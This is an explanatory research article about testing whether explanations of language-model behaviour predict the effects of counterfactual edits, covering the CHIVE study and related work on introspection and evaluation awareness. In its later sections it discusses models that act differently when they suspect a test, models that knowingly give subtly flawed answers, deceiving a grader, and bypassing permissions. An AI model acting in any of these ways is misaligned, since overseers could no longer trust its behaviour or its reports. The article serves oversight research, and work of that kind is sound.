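One defence of these tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, not choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using four published cases in which an NLA had helped to explain a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the explanation, and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which could have made the task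 easier. Still, the result suggests that finding out which hypothesis is true is often harder than coming up with plausible ones.

### Training models to explain themselves

The researchers also used CHIVE's investigations to train two target models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. In one version, the model was given its own conversation and trained to predict whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Both models' predictions improved substantially on new investigations and were about as good as those Opus 4.8 made from the same conversations.

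The models had not necessarily learned to observe their own workings, because when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which used the CHIVE pipeline for part of its training data, found that on a different set of tasks, a model trained to answer questions about itself beat two larger models trained on the same data.

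In the other version, the models learned to write full explanations like the randomNum report, including the edits that would support them. The researchers gave these explanations to five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and asked about the edits in investigations the trained models had not seen. Before training, the models' explanations helped none of the simulators. After training, they helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate.

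The trained models learned to produce confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but these claims were often wrong. Explanations containing them can still help a weak simulator by pointing to relevant parts of a long conversation. A strong simulator probably identifies those parts without help, so it has less to gain, and false claims can still mislead it.

Another test shows that training on good explanations can teach a model to cite an influence whether or not it affected the answer. The researchers asked the models to judge disputes in which users had added their own opinions, and then to explain the verdicts. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion. After training, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B distinguished the two kinds of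 case better, at 61% and 31%.

Mayne and colleagues may have found more positive results because their task was simpler. Their models explained a choice between two answers based on a short list of characteristics, while CHIVE selects odd behaviour in long, untidy conversations, where explanations may be less reliable for predicting what a model does.

### Causes that no clean edit can isolate

Anyone who can run an edit doesn't need to predict its effect. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and describe their evaluation as a proxy for questions that nobody can check directly. Developers already use activation-reading tools for such questions in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. If the tools didn't help on questions with known answers, that would be a reason to trust them less on the ones nobody can check.

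The proxy has limits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A plan to deceive a grader might be represented more clearly in the activations. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, for example that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. A tool could detect such a belief without being able to predict the effect of an edit. But the researchers note that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief, so it still depends on an untested counterfactual.

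*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* is a shorter account of the study. In a comment published with it, one of the researchers describes two cases in which prompt-based tests may be impractical.

In the first, a model avoids harming someone because it suspects a test but never mentions this suspicion. The ideal edit would remove the suspicion and leave everything else unchanged, but adding "this is not a test" might make the model more suspicious. A tester could make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model causes harm more often, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could, for example, kill someone. The added details might also affect the decision for reasons unrelated to suspicion.

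Comparing tests with ordinary conversations doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts from standard tests with prompts from WildChat, and acknowledges that they also differ in topic, style and length. In the same study, changing the models' activations along a direction associated with this distinction affected how often several models mentioned being tested. This method avoids rewriting the prompt, but it has the same confound if the direction also captures topic or style. The study also found that representing a prompt as a test, mentioning this and acting on it are related but not equivalent, so a change in how often a model mentions being tested does not show that its other behaviour would change.

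In the second case, a model knowingly gives an answer with a flaw too subtle for people to notice. The tester could easily edit the prompt but couldn't measure the response, because nobody could tell which answers were flawed. An activation tool might detect that the model recognises the flaw. Researchers could check the tool on flaws that people can notice, but they would have to assume that it also works on the ones they can't.
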